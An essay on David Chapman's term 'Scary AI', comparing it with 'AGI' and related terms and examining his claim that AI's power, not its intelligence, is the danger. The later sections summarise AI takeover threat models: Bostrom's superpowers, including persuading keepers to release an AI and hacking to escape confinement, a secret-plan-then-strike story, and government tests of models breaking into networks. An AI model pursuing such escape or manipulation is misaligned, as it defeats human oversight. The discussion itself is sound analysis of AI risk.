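# "Scary AI": David Chapman's replacement for "AGI"

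## What David Chapman means by "Scary AI"

"Scary AI" is a name for hypothetical artificial intelligence that could cause a catastrophe, however it works. The term comes from David Chapman's *Better without AI* (2023), a book for general readers about the dangers of AI. It covers what other writers on AI risk usually mean by "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence", terms that Chapman thinks confuse the discussion. By using "Scary AI" instead, he acknowledges that many people fear some future kind of AI without specifying what that kind would be.

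One page of the book is titled "Scary AI". Matt Arnold, who reads the book aloud with Chapman's permission on the podcast *Fluidity*, summarizes the page briefly. He says that most stories of an AI apocalypse involve a future AI that is "qualitatively different" from today's, but nobody can explain clearly why it would be so much more dangerous than the AIs people already use. He adds that while people puzzle over this, they neglect the risks of existing and near-future technology and ways to prevent them.

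Chapman's account of Scary AI is closer to a complaint than to a definition. He identifies it by its role in other people's stories about the end of the world, and he doubts that those stories have a clear subject.

Three older terms overlap with "Scary AI". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks, rather than doing one thing well, though definitions differ widely. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction that draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses AlphaGo as an example of a program that is not general. AlphaGo had just beaten the human champion at the board game Go, but it had nothing like people's "flexible, cross-domain intelligence". Superintelligence means AI far more intelligent than any human. Transformative AI means AI that changes society as much as the industrial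 revolution did. People who use this term define it only by the AI's effect, not by how the AI works, so it is the closest of the three to Chapman's term.

### The author and the book

Chapman wrote a doctoral thesis in artificial intelligence at MIT and a book on the subject, *Vision, Instruction, and Action*. Most of his other writing is about meaning and the limits of rational systems. *About my sites* describes *Meaningness*, a long web book on purpose, ethics, self and society, and *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, a book about what he calls meta-rationality, which is skill in using systematic reasoning in technical fields while attending to the contexts and purposes that formal methods leave out. He also founded, ran and sold a biotech informatics company, which he suggests may explain his practical bent and his impatience with philosophical theories that only work if the world is very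 different from how it looks.

These habits show in how he handles AI, since he doesn't deduce its dangers from a definition of intelligence. According to a summary on the podcast directory Chartable, Chapman thinks nobody needs precise, explicit definitions of "science" and "intelligence", but people who discuss transformative AI rely on unstated models of both, and it matters if the models are wrong. So a loose word troubles him less than one that sounds exact and brings in assumptions nobody has checked.

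Chapman published *Better without AI* free on the web in 2023, soon after ChatGPT had made fluent text generators famous. It was online by 1 June, when the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that Chapman "is good on scary AI". Chapman's later revision quotes the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence declaration that the Center for AI Safety released at the end of May 2023. A 218-page paperback followed on 29 December.

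Chapman uses "current AI" to mean the systems of early 2023, specifically the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media and the first generation of ChatGPT. Timon Ruban, who reviewed the paperback on Goodreads in April 2024, thought many of its claims were out of date within months of publication.

The book has five chapters.

1. "What is the Scary kind of AI?" goes through the usual answers to that question, among them superintelligence, self-awareness and autonomous agency.
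2. "Apocalypse now" is Chapman's case that existing AI already does serious harm. It includes his main disaster scenario, about the recommender systems of "Mooglebook", his invented name for the large technology companies whose AI selects what people see online.
3. "Practical actions you can take against AI risks" has advice for the public, computer professionals, funders, governments, and organisations that work on AI ethics and safety.
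4. "Technological transformation without Scary AI" is about getting the hoped-for benefits of advanced AI, such as faster medical progress, by other means.
5. "A future we would like" turns from technology to what people want from the future, and what role AI should have in it.

The third chapter contains Chapman's main practical proposals. He wants people to end digital surveillance, because the databases of personal information it produces are a main resource for harmful AI. He wants governments and engineers to make computers secure by design, and everyone to distrust machine learning, which he considers unreliable in ways that can't be fixed. He calls for more science and engineering in a field that he thinks runs largely on trial and error. He also asks readers to resist the ideologies that recommender systems spread, to recognise that AI is probably doing net harm, and to give it a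 bad public image.

An appendix, *Gradient Dissent*, makes the technical argument against neural networks, the technology beneath nearly all of today's AI. Its summary in the *Fluidity* episode list describes these networks as "exceptionally error prone, deceptive, poorly understood, and dangerous" and recommends replacing them with something better. Someone could reject all of that and still accept what Chapman says about Scary AI. An AI that became far more reliable would lose many of the faults described in the appendix, but might be more dangerous as a result.

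### Between AI ethics and AI safety

Chapman places the book between two fields that have often been in conflict. He describes AI ethics as concerned with how states and powerful companies now use AI to sort people unfairly, often along old lines of discrimination, and AI safety as concerned with extreme scenarios in which some future technology causes human extinction. The boundaries are looser in practice, since many people who call their work AI safety study fraud, hacking or other misuse of existing systems.

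The two fields compete for attention and money, and the quarrel gets personal. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes some of the people who warn of doom as members of a powerful technology elite, some of them influenced by longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions. It charges that a dogmatic longtermist would willingly sacrifice the well-being of people alive today to prevent a prophesied extinction. Safety researchers reply that unfair credit scores matter little compared with the death of everyone.

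Chapman thinks each side is wrong to dismiss the other. But he focuses on a range of dangers that he believes both have neglected. He considers them more serious than the harms AI ethics deals with and more likely than the ones AI safety deals with. He calls such a disaster a "moderate apocalypse".

Chapman means "scary" as a dry joke. The disasters he has in mind range from somewhere above those that kill a few million people to "the scale of our history's worst wars and oppressions". The Second World War would count as moderate. Such a disaster would typically result from confusion rather than malevolent robots. AI systems that nobody understands make more and more of the important social and cultural decisions, and people lose their ability to make sense of the world and therefore to act. They may become helpless, or they may revolt against the machines and wreck systems they need for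 survival.

Schneier's post illustrates who might want this middle ground. He had signed the Statement on AI Risk, which reads in part: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Two days of headlines about extinction then surprised him, because he doesn't believe that AI threatens human extinction. When he signed, he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and he was happy to group AI with them as a risk to take seriously without panicking. Pandemics and nuclear wars are also roughly what Chapman means by moderate apocalypses. Schneier also agreed with three critics of the Statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, that existing AI already causes concentrated harm and that this more urgent risk deserves more weight.

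Chapman's case that the middle ground is likely is weaker than it first looks. He has two reasons for leaving the extreme scenarios aside, and only one is about likelihood. The other, in Arnold's summary of the page on superintelligence, is that "no one has any idea how to prevent them", though they could happen in principle. The book therefore takes up moderate catastrophes, where pragmatic measures might help. That is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it isn't evidence about which disaster is coming. People who expect a sudden jump to superintelligence tend to think the future will be either very good or very bad, with not much in between. To them, Chapman seems to focus on the moderate apocalypse because it is easier to address, not because it is more likely.

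Chapman can reply that most of his measures would also be useful if the pessimists turned out to be right. In many stories about a hostile superintelligence, for instance, it breaks into computers early on. More secure computers would make that harder for a superintelligence as well as for a criminal gang.

### A category or a placeholder?

Chapman capitalizes "Scary" deliberately and uses the term in two chapter titles. He means one of them, "What is the Scary kind of AI?", as a real question. In the pages under it, he considers several candidates for the special ingredient, and finds each one either too vague to explain the danger or unnecessary for it. Self-awareness is too vague because people feel strongly that some such feature must be a prerequisite of intelligence, but have no coherent account of what it is or what it does. Agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, is unnecessary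 because the risk remains when he removes "real" agency from the scenario. His closest thing to a positive answer is that the danger lies in power, and that intelligence matters only so far as it brings power.

By the fourth chapter, Chapman has not fully answered the question of what Scary AI is, but he can still use the term. "Technological transformation without Scary AI" proposes doing without it, whatever it is. Chapman starts with the best motive for building more powerful AI, the hope of progress in fields such as medicine. He suggests that AI may be unnecessary for that progress, or even irrelevant to it, and that a good deal of science would speed up if institutions stopped obstructing it. Where AI would help, he wants people to build narrow systems for particular technical tasks, which he considers "probably feasible, useful, and safe".

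Others have since given similar advice in the standard vocabulary. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls on humanity to close the gates to AGI and superintelligence and to build other kinds of AI instead. People must then recognize when a system is approaching either one, which depends heavily on how they define the two terms. Chapman avoids the need for those definitions, at least on the surface.

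Scary AI is supposed to be a future technology whose exceptional danger nobody can explain, yet Chapman also holds that the danger is already here. If he is right, it is hard to see what the word "Scary" adds. According to the summary of "Apocalypse now" in Arnold's episode of 6 November 2023, current systems "pose apocalyptic risks even without further technology development". The chapter also sketches a possible path to human extinction in the near term. Chapman's advice on existing and near-future systems is "We should shut them down", without waiting to see whether someone can make them safe.

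If "Scary AI" is a category covering any AI that could cause a catastrophe, then by Chapman's own account it includes the recommender systems of 2023 and isn't hypothetical. Such a category is workable. The blog dw2blog proposes one called "PCAI" and lists some of the ways a catastrophe could happen: bad actors abuse a system, well-meaning people in a hurry make a mistake with one, or AI changes employment and social media so quickly that politicians make terrible decisions. Existing products could be checked against that list. But Chapman's fourth chapter would read oddly under this definition, because he thinks we already have such AI.

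The term makes better sense as a placeholder for whatever people fear when they fear a future AI unlike today's. Chapman uses it without believing that anyone, himself included, has a good description of that thing. To the question of when AGI or its equivalent will arrive, he replies that "we don't have a coherent description of what 'it' is". On this reading, his two claims don't conflict, and one supports the other. If AI without the special ingredient can already do catastrophic damage, the ingredient can't be what makes AI dangerous, and it is unsurprising that nobody manages to say what it is.

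The placeholder has two drawbacks, however. Readers tend to fill it in for themselves, and a slightly silly name for a danger invites people to laugh at it. Brigitte Gemme, another Goodreads reviewer, took the book's first lesson to be that people should stop worrying about "scary AI", which she glossed as the "paperclip-apocalypse style", after the thought experiment in which an AI with a trivial goal turns the whole world into paperclips. Chapman doesn't go that far. He calls the extreme scenarios possible in principle and leaves them aside because he has no remedy to offer.

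The more serious problem is with the advice to build narrow tools. To follow it, an engineer has to know which tools are safe, and narrowness is the only test given. A recommender system, which only picks the next item to show someone, is about as narrow as software gets, yet it is Chapman's leading example of an AI that could bring down a society. So narrowness can't be what makes a tool safe. Perhaps what matters is that the tool is "technical", and a program that predicts protein shapes is safer than one that picks the news because it doesn't directly influence what millions of people believe. But then safety would depend on how much power a system has over people, whether the system is broad or narrow.

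## Why Chapman avoids "AGI", and how his term differs from the usual vocabulary

Most people who fear a future AI unlike today's call it "artificial general intelligence". Chapman devotes a page to the phrase, and Arnold summarizes his conclusion as "all three words there are misleading when trying to understand risks". This objection is only about risk, so Chapman could accept that the phrase is adequate for other purposes.

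"AGI" began as the name of a research goal, and people who worried about that goal later adopted it. In about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about building AI with broad, human-level abilities. They had considered "Real AI", but it seemed too provocative. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". "General" distinguished their goal from the programs of the time, which each did one narrow task, such as filtering spam or reading zip codes.

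### Word by word

"Artificial" is the least harmful word in "AGI", since few people misjudge a danger just because it is called artificial. A 2025 post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, *Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI*, complains that the word just means "man made" and so fits nearly everything its author interacts with. Chapman has more reason to object, because his main disaster scenario needs people as well as software. In it, recommender systems choose what users see, users react, and companies profit from the reaction. A reader looking for an artificial culprit could overlook the human part.

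"General" is a worse guide to danger, because the breadth of a system's abilities doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, could play video games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it wasn't dangerous. Some people call systems like Gato AGI because one model does so many tasks, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes "Pandemic AI", a system that could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Such a system would be dangerous even if it couldn't play games or hold a conversation.

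Generality probably still raises the risk, because a system that can pick up new skills can pick up dangerous ones that its makers never thought to check for. A chess program will not unexpectedly create a virus. So Chapman is right that the word misleads, but calling generality irrelevant would go too far.

Chapman avoids the word "intelligence" because he thinks the danger lies in power. The word also encourages people to argue about whether machines really think, as if safety depended on the answer. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, compares this to proving that submarines don't really swim. The proof might be correct, but "the submarine can just nuke you anyway". Chapman criticises rationalists, but Alexander, a leading rationalist, agrees with him on this point. Alexander also warns that anyone who treats the line between narrow and general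 AI as real will end up confused.

People who work on AI risk can be confused about the term too. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, a commenter on LessWrong noticed that many of them used "AGI" to mean AI that kills everyone unless someone first aligns it, that is, gives it goals compatible with human survival. The commenter objected that the letters don't stand for that, and argued that GPT-4 was already AGI because it was plainly not narrow and did at least as well as a randomly chosen person on most tasks that people can set and complete in text. By that standard, GPT-4's inability to write a coherent series of novels didn't disqualify it, since most people can't write one either.

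Another participant accepted this as a reading of the words but thought it missed what matters. In this participant's view, humans are important because they can keep making technological progress, up to and including building superintelligence, and "AGI" seemed a reasonable name for a machine that could do the same. The first commenter agreed that this was an important threshold but preferred another name for it, such as "transformative AI". The two hardly disagreed about GPT-4. Using "AGI" to name an important threshold wasn't confined to LessWrong. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, observes that some people use the term to mark the point where extreme risks begin.

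### Too vague, or about the wrong thing?

Chapman objects that "AGI" draws attention to the wrong features, a problem that would remain even if the term were well defined. Most of the critics who attacked the term in 2025 and 2026 objected instead that nobody knows what it means, which a good definition would fix.

In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Julian Togelius (2025) tries to find a good definition of AGI before giving up. Togelius is an AI researcher who had himself written a short book called *Artificial General Intelligence*. He rules out defining AGI as a system that solves every possible problem, because the No Free Lunch theorem shows that no method can be best at all of them. The most defensible definition he can find is a system that does about 90% of economically important non-physical tasks as well and as cheaply as an average professional, with minimal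 instruction.

But which tasks are important depends on the technology people already have. Monks once copied books by hand, and typesetting used to be a job. Taken literally, the definition implies that AGI has arrived several times in history. Togelius considers fixing the list of tasks as of January 2025, but thinks the resulting definition would be too short-lived for such a famous concept. That seems a little harsh, since economists measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods that they update from time to time. His advice to replace "AGI" with something more precise in arguments is easier to accept. He also thinks the term frightens people who hear it as the name of their replacement, and that this is a bad way to begin an honest discussion. He would presumably dislike "Scary AI" for the same reason.

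*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that talk of AGI worsens six traps in how researchers choose their goals. One is the "illusion of consensus", in which a familiar word hides that people want different things. Another is "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper identifies at least eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system can do, its success on data it did not see in training, and performance that surprises people. It recommends that researchers pursue many specific goals instead of AGI.

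Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the term is nebulous, but they try to make it precise. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they take ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of test results. They give each ability a weight of 10% and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. A system that passes everything scores 100% and counts as AGI.

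GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5's scores on individual abilities were very uneven, which the total doesn't show. It earned all ten points for mathematics and all ten for reading and writing, seven for reasoning, four for vision, and none for storing new long-term memories.

The total also depends on how the scores are combined, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) examines in response. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores. They also admit that other weights would be reasonable. Blili-Hamelin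 and colleagues had already warned that any definition of intelligence involves a judgement about which abilities are desirable. Here that judgement is at least explicit in the weights, which anyone can change.

This answers the charge of vagueness well, but it doesn't address Chapman's objection. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI, and they list Pandemic AI separately, along with "Cyberwarfare AI", which could attack power grids and financial systems. A system might therefore be catastrophic despite a low AGI score. And a score of 100% only means that a system has the abilities of a very proficient, well-educated adult, and there are already many such adults. Such a system would be frightening because its owner could run a million copies of it, which the score doesn't measure.

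In early 2026 people still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. In January the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) announced in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* that generality "has been achieved". In February four academics, Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that human-level machine intelligence had arrived by any reasonable criteria. According to Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, they require breadth and depth of ability but not perfection.

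Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), checked current AI against the main definitions and found that it met none of them. On DeepMind's scale, for example, it counted as "emerging" AGI but not yet as "competent" AGI, which must match the median skilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* praised Todd's rigour and defended "AGI" as a "useful anchoring concept" even though its meaning has drifted.

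Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *The term "AGI" is almost useless at this point* (2026) why such people can't settle the matter. AI's abilities are jagged, so it has met some definitions of AGI and is still far short of others. If it had improved evenly, it would have met them all at about the same time. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which people could usefully point at from far away. Now that AI is inside the cloud, one person uses "AGI" to mean today's best chatbot and another uses it to mean a machine that could run civilization alone.

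In Toner's essay, the word "fuzzy" links to Chapman's page on nebulosity, his word for the cloud-like quality of things that are "real, but impossible to completely pin down", as he puts it on Meaningness. In *Clouds and eggplants*, he says that someone approaching a cloud can't tell exactly when they have entered it, which is very close to Toner's account of AGI. Neither thinks that fuzziness alone ruins a concept, and Toner mentions love and justice as fuzzy concepts that are useful. Chapman therefore can't reject "AGI" merely for being nebulous, since by his own account nearly every useful word is. He must also claim that the term misdirects people about risk.

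### What each term picks out

In the timeline *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, the writer Jasmine Sun sorts definitions by whether they concern how an AI thinks, how general it is, how well it performs, or what impact it has. The main terms in the debate about risk differ in similar ways.

| Term | Defining feature | What would show that it had arrived |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Breadth of ability | Human-level results across a wide range of tasks |
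| Superintelligence | Degree of ability | Results far beyond the best people in nearly every field |
| Transformative AI | Size of the effect on society | Change on the scale of the industrial revolution |
| Scary AI | Harm | A catastrophe, or a convincing account of how the AI could cause one |

Neither "Transformative AI" nor "Scary AI" refers to what is inside the machine, but the two terms cover different things. An AI that cured most diseases and did no harm would be transformative without being scary. A disaster that killed ten million people would easily qualify as one of Chapman's moderate apocalypses, but it might change society less than the steam engine did.

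Chapman doesn't adopt "transformative AI" even when discussing AI's possible benefits. In Arnold's summary, he accepts that AI may radically speed up technology, and that the result might be extremely good or extremely bad. But nobody has a good explanation of how either would happen, so it is hard to predict "which, or when, or whether". He suggests that guiding the future well may depend more on finding out what causes technological progress than on reasoning about AI. His objection is mainly to how people use the term, because they can define an AI by its enormous effect and then forecast when it will arrive without explaining what would cause that effect.

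Chapman's own term is open to the same objection. A participant in the LessWrong thread *Is there actually a reason to use the term AGI/ASI anymore?* says that "transformative AI" was an attempt to avoid the question of which capabilities will matter, and takes the term's relative disuse as a sign that most discussions can't avoid it. "Scary AI" avoids the question too, because an engineer can't tell from the name which systems it covers, and an answer that comes only after a catastrophe is much less useful.

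Defining something by the harm it does can work. "Poison" is defined this way, and toxicologists can usually identify one before anybody swallows it because they know a good deal about doses and mechanisms. Similarly, "Pandemic AI" specifies both a harm and the ability that would produce it, so testers can check whether a model has that ability. Chapman deliberately leaves the ability unspecified. Inspecting the software might not be enough either, since a recommender system, his favourite example, could be harmless in a small bookshop but dangerous when it chooses the news for two billion people.

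Toner's proposed replacements for "AGI" deal with this better because each links an ability to a consequence, whereas "AGI" gives only the ability and "Scary AI" only the consequence. She asks people who expect AI to change everything to say which milestone would do it, and why. Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent mass unemployment. AI that no longer needed humans to supply its energy and chips could dispense with them.

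Toner still recommends "superintelligence" for AI that is simply far beyond today's, because she considers it distant enough to refer to clearly. A LessWrong user who linkposted her essay under the same title disagreed, expecting superintelligence fairly soon in fields where a computer can check the answers. If that is right, "superintelligence" will lose its usefulness as a term, as "AGI" has.

### A critic whom rationalists read

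Much of this vocabulary comes from a small subculture of transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists. In *agi (disambiguation)*, Sun traces the whole way people talk about AI, including the risk scenarios in policy debates, to about fifty people in that subculture. The number is surely rhetorical, but the vocabulary's origin helps explain why Chapman pays so much attention to words. He had been arguing with rationalists for years about how concepts work before he wrote about AI risk.

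Chapman and the rationalists disagree about where vagueness comes from. In remarks reprinted in *A curriculum for meta-rationality* (2019), he distinguishes ambiguous language, uncertain knowledge, and indefiniteness in the world itself. He thinks rationalists deal with ambiguity and uncertainty, which are "problems in the map", but generally ignore indefiniteness, which belongs to the territory. His standard example is the eggplant. He asks whether the green cap is part of it, and where an unpicked eggplant ends and the bush begins. On Meaningness he says that no further research would answer these questions, and that this is "awkward for rationalist epistemologies", which need beliefs to be about something definite.

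Rationalists can answer that they already knew things don't have sharp borders, as one of Chapman's readers points out in *Comments on "Interlude"*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, made a similar point in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*. He imagines every object as a point in a space with a dimension for each of its properties, so that robins form a cluster, and the word "robin" refers to that cluster without a strict boundary. But he also draws a cloud around a single robin to represent somebody's uncertainty about its exact mass and volume, which weighing the bird would reduce. Chapman's eggplant, by contrast, stays indefinite however carefully anyone examines it. The reader thought there was something subtle and important in this, even though the claim that things lack sharp borders sounds obvious.

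Other rationalists and people close to their community are divided over Chapman's ideas. *Metarationality* (2017), a blog post by a self-described "STEM nerd", reports a lot of excitement about them among people with technical backgrounds. It also quotes a LessWrong commenter called Viliam, who was not excited and pointed to the many practical tools in Yudkowsky's essays, such as Bayes' theorem and the planning fallacy.

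Given this history, Chapman's treatment of "AGI" is oddly similar to a famous piece of rationalist advice. Yudkowsky tells people who are stuck in an argument to "taboo" the troublesome word, as in the party game, and say what they mean without it. For example, two people might disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there. If they stop using the word "sound", one talks about vibrations in the air and the other about the experience of hearing, and they find that they agree. Togelius and Toner recommend much the same thing for "AGI".

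Chapman drops the word "AGI" but replaces it with another label instead of a description, so Yudkowsky could fairly say that Chapman has done only half the exercise. Chapman would answer that he tried the other half and it failed, because people who give up the word "AGI" turn out to have no clear description of what they fear. Tabooing "Scary AI" as well leaves "AI that could cause a catastrophe", which explains why people are worried but still doesn't describe a machine.

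### Who else says "Scary AI"

Hardly anyone seems to have taken up the term. The most prominent mention is Schneier's recommendation of June 2023, a single line among other reading suggestions at the end of a post. He writes "scary AI" in lower case, so he may have meant it as an ordinary description. In January 2025, the user chavenet posted the book to the community site MetaFilter under the title *Moderate apocalypses*, taken from a different phrase of Chapman's. Toner links to Chapman's page on nebulosity but uses none of his vocabulary for AI.

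Writers who dislike "AGI" have tended to invent their own replacements. *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from the 2026 book *Obsolete*, rejects "AGI" partly because the term focuses on whether a machine thinks like a human, which is close to Chapman's complaint. It proposes "the Obsoleting Machine" instead, meaning a machine that produces labor. Wood (2025), in *An audacious singularity analogy*, uses "Catastrophic General Intelligence" for the horrific outcome that people should try to avoid. This term emphasizes harm, as Chapman wanted, but keeps "General" and "Intelligence", which he was trying to get rid of.

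## Why Chapman fears AI's power rather than its intelligence

Chapman explains his view of the danger on a page called "Fear AI power". Arnold reads the page aloud in the Fluidity episode *Fear Power, Not Intelligence* (2023) and gives its main claim in the episode notes: "Superintelligence should scare us only insofar as it grants superpowers." Superpowers are extraordinary practical abilities, such as breaking into almost any computer or talking almost anybody into anything.

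1. Superintelligence matters only if it brings superpowers. A brilliant machine that couldn't affect anything would harm nobody.
2. Writers on AI risk mostly assume that superintelligence would bring superpowers. They seldom explain which ones, or how.
3. AI is dangerous when it creates large, unchecked pools of power.
4. Those pools are dangerous whether people or AI systems exploit them.
5. So the best protection may be to work out which powers are plausible and guard against the specific harms each could do.

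A pool of power is a place where a great deal of control has built up and nobody can easily stop whoever gets hold of it. Insecure computers are one example. Chapman thinks nearly all computer systems are easy to break into because their builders have little incentive to make them secure, so anyone who could exploit the weaknesses on a large scale would gain control over banks, hospitals and power stations at once. Databases of personal information are another pool. Chapman worries most about a third, the influence of recommender systems over what people believe.

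The first step is hard to dispute. The fourth is useful to Chapman because it lets people prepare for a disaster without first settling whether a machine can have goals. A hospital is in the same trouble whether a criminal gang or a runaway program disabled its computers. But the two cases become less alike once the attack is under way. Police can arrest a gang, and a gang usually wants a ransom and a working economy to spend it in. An AI system might have no use for either, and it might have copies elsewhere.

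Most of the disagreement is about the second step, from intelligence to power, and Chapman's final advice depends on that step more than he admits. People can list the ways intelligence brings power and defend against them if there are only a few particular ones, but any list will be incomplete if intelligence brings power in general.

### The chimpanzee argument

The usual argument that intelligence brings power in general compares humans with chimpanzees. Humans are rather like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and humans control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees. An AI smarter than us by a similar margin would presumably control our future. The essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* concedes that the comparison is "pretty compelling" before questioning it. Yudkowsky used the analogy in 2017 against François Chollet, an AI researcher who had argued that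 an intelligence explosion was implausible.

Chapman replies that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Important technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution rather than better brains. The much larger jump in power that began with the industrial revolution almost certainly had nothing to do with innate intelligence either.

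Chapman overstates the early part of this. People had fire and spears long before they had farms, and they reached Australia by boat tens of thousands of years ago, so they could already do things chimpanzees couldn't. Still, his point holds because hunters with spears had much the same kind of brain as the people who run governments with nuclear weapons.

The best answer to Chapman is that chimpanzees had just as long to build up a culture and accumulated almost nothing. Putting a chimpanzee in a human culture is not enough either. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never said a word, while the boy started to imitate her food barks. It seems that only a certain kind of mind can build up a culture like ours. On this view, intelligence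 did bring power, after a very long delay.

Bostrom had already made this point in *Superintelligence*, nine years before Chapman's book. He attributes human dominance to slightly expanded mental faculties that let people pass on culture more efficiently, so knowledge builds up over generations. Chapman is therefore arguing against a cruder version of the chimpanzee argument than the one in the best-known book on the subject.

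AI might skip the delay. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes large models as a technology that lets people use information "other humans have accumulated", in the tradition of writing and pictures. It concludes that thinking of the models mainly as intelligent agents is a mistake. Someone who fears AI could accept this description and draw the opposite conclusion, since a system trained on much of what people have ever written starts with the culture that took our ancestors so long to build. It might also add to that culture much faster, because a company can copy a trained model in minutes, while each person who wants to know chemistry has to study it.

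*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding 2020) rejects the analogy for a different reason. It calls the gap in understanding and technology between modern humans and chimpanzees a "zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and hardly any cumulative culture, and humans have both. An AI could surpass people at these things, but it couldn't be the first to have them. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts, adds that human power comes from large groups with shared knowledge. To overpower humanity, an AI would have to outdo all of those people and their tools, which is much harder than outthinking one person.

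Vinding's argument shows that we can't use the chimpanzee comparison to estimate the size of the next gap, but the gap could still be large. The British army of 1825 had language, science and a cumulative culture, and it would have lost very quickly to the British army of 2025. Chapman could use the same example, because the armies differ by two centuries of technology and not in intelligence. It's still an open question whether more intelligence would produce technology faster. Chapman says the role of intelligence in developing science and technology is "mainly unknown", which was fair in 2023.

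### Bostrom's six superpowers

Chapman also claims that writers on AI risk rarely examine the supposed superpowers, "and never in detail". But Bostrom's book has a chapter called "Cognitive superpowers", in which he lists six, and *Superintelligence 8* records that an online reading group devoted a week to it.

| Superpower | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
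| Strategizing | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruit human supporters, or persuade its keepers to release it |
| Hacking | Escape confinement, steal money, and take over computers and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Invent weapons and build systems of surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence and equipment |

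Bostrom did say which powers he meant, but Chapman's criticism is stronger on how an AI would get them. Bostrom argues that an AI that was good enough at intelligence amplification could use it to acquire the other five powers. His argument therefore depends heavily on intelligence amplification, and nobody in 2014 could describe in much detail how that would work. He then tells a story in which the AI plans in secret and then strikes, perhaps with tiny manufactured weapons. He offers the weapons only as an illustration, because he thinks a superintelligence would probably come up with something better.

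Chapman finds this sort of argument frustrating, since nobody can check a plan that only a superintelligence could think of. Yudkowsky usually answers that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict a single move. That is true, but the beginner knows the rules and the champion's record. Outside chess, nobody can list all the possible actions, and a plan may fail because a factory is late or an experiment takes three years. It is reasonable to expect a superintelligence to surprise us, but less reasonable to be sure it would get around every obstacle.

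### A calmer argument from power

Arvind Narayanan, one of the critics of the Statement on AI Risk with whom Schneier agreed, reached a similar starting point in 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects should be judged by its power rather than its intelligence. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Like Chapman, they observe that people today are biologically very similar to people before technology, but more powerful because of their knowledge and tools.

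Narayanan and Kapoor are much less alarmed than Chapman. They expect AI to spread only as fast as organisations can change, as electricity did. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because they had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers first. In medicine and other risky fields, people have good reason to wait for evidence that a system works. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in its makers' tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. If people give AI power slowly, they have time to notice such failures and limit what it can do.

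Chapman thinks that people have already handed a great deal of power to systems they did not yet understand. This explains most of the difference between his advice and that of Narayanan and Kapoor. He wants to shut down existing and near-future AI. They want societies to become more resilient, and they worry that drastic restrictions would concentrate power in the few organisations still allowed to build AI. By Chapman's own argument, that would also be dangerous, because those organisations would hold a great deal of power with few checks on it.

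Their argument is strongest when an AI needs somebody's permission to act, as when a hospital decides whether to install a diagnostic system. It is weaker when an AI can act without permission, for example by hacking the hospital.

### Hacking

The best evidence on whether ability turns into power comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It then built harder tests, and Zero Energy is the hardest so far.

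The institute spent five months designing, building and securing this network with a security firm's help, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The network follows many best practices for defence and, unlike the institute's earlier ones, has no deliberately planted way in. Three OpenAI models tried to break into it without human help.

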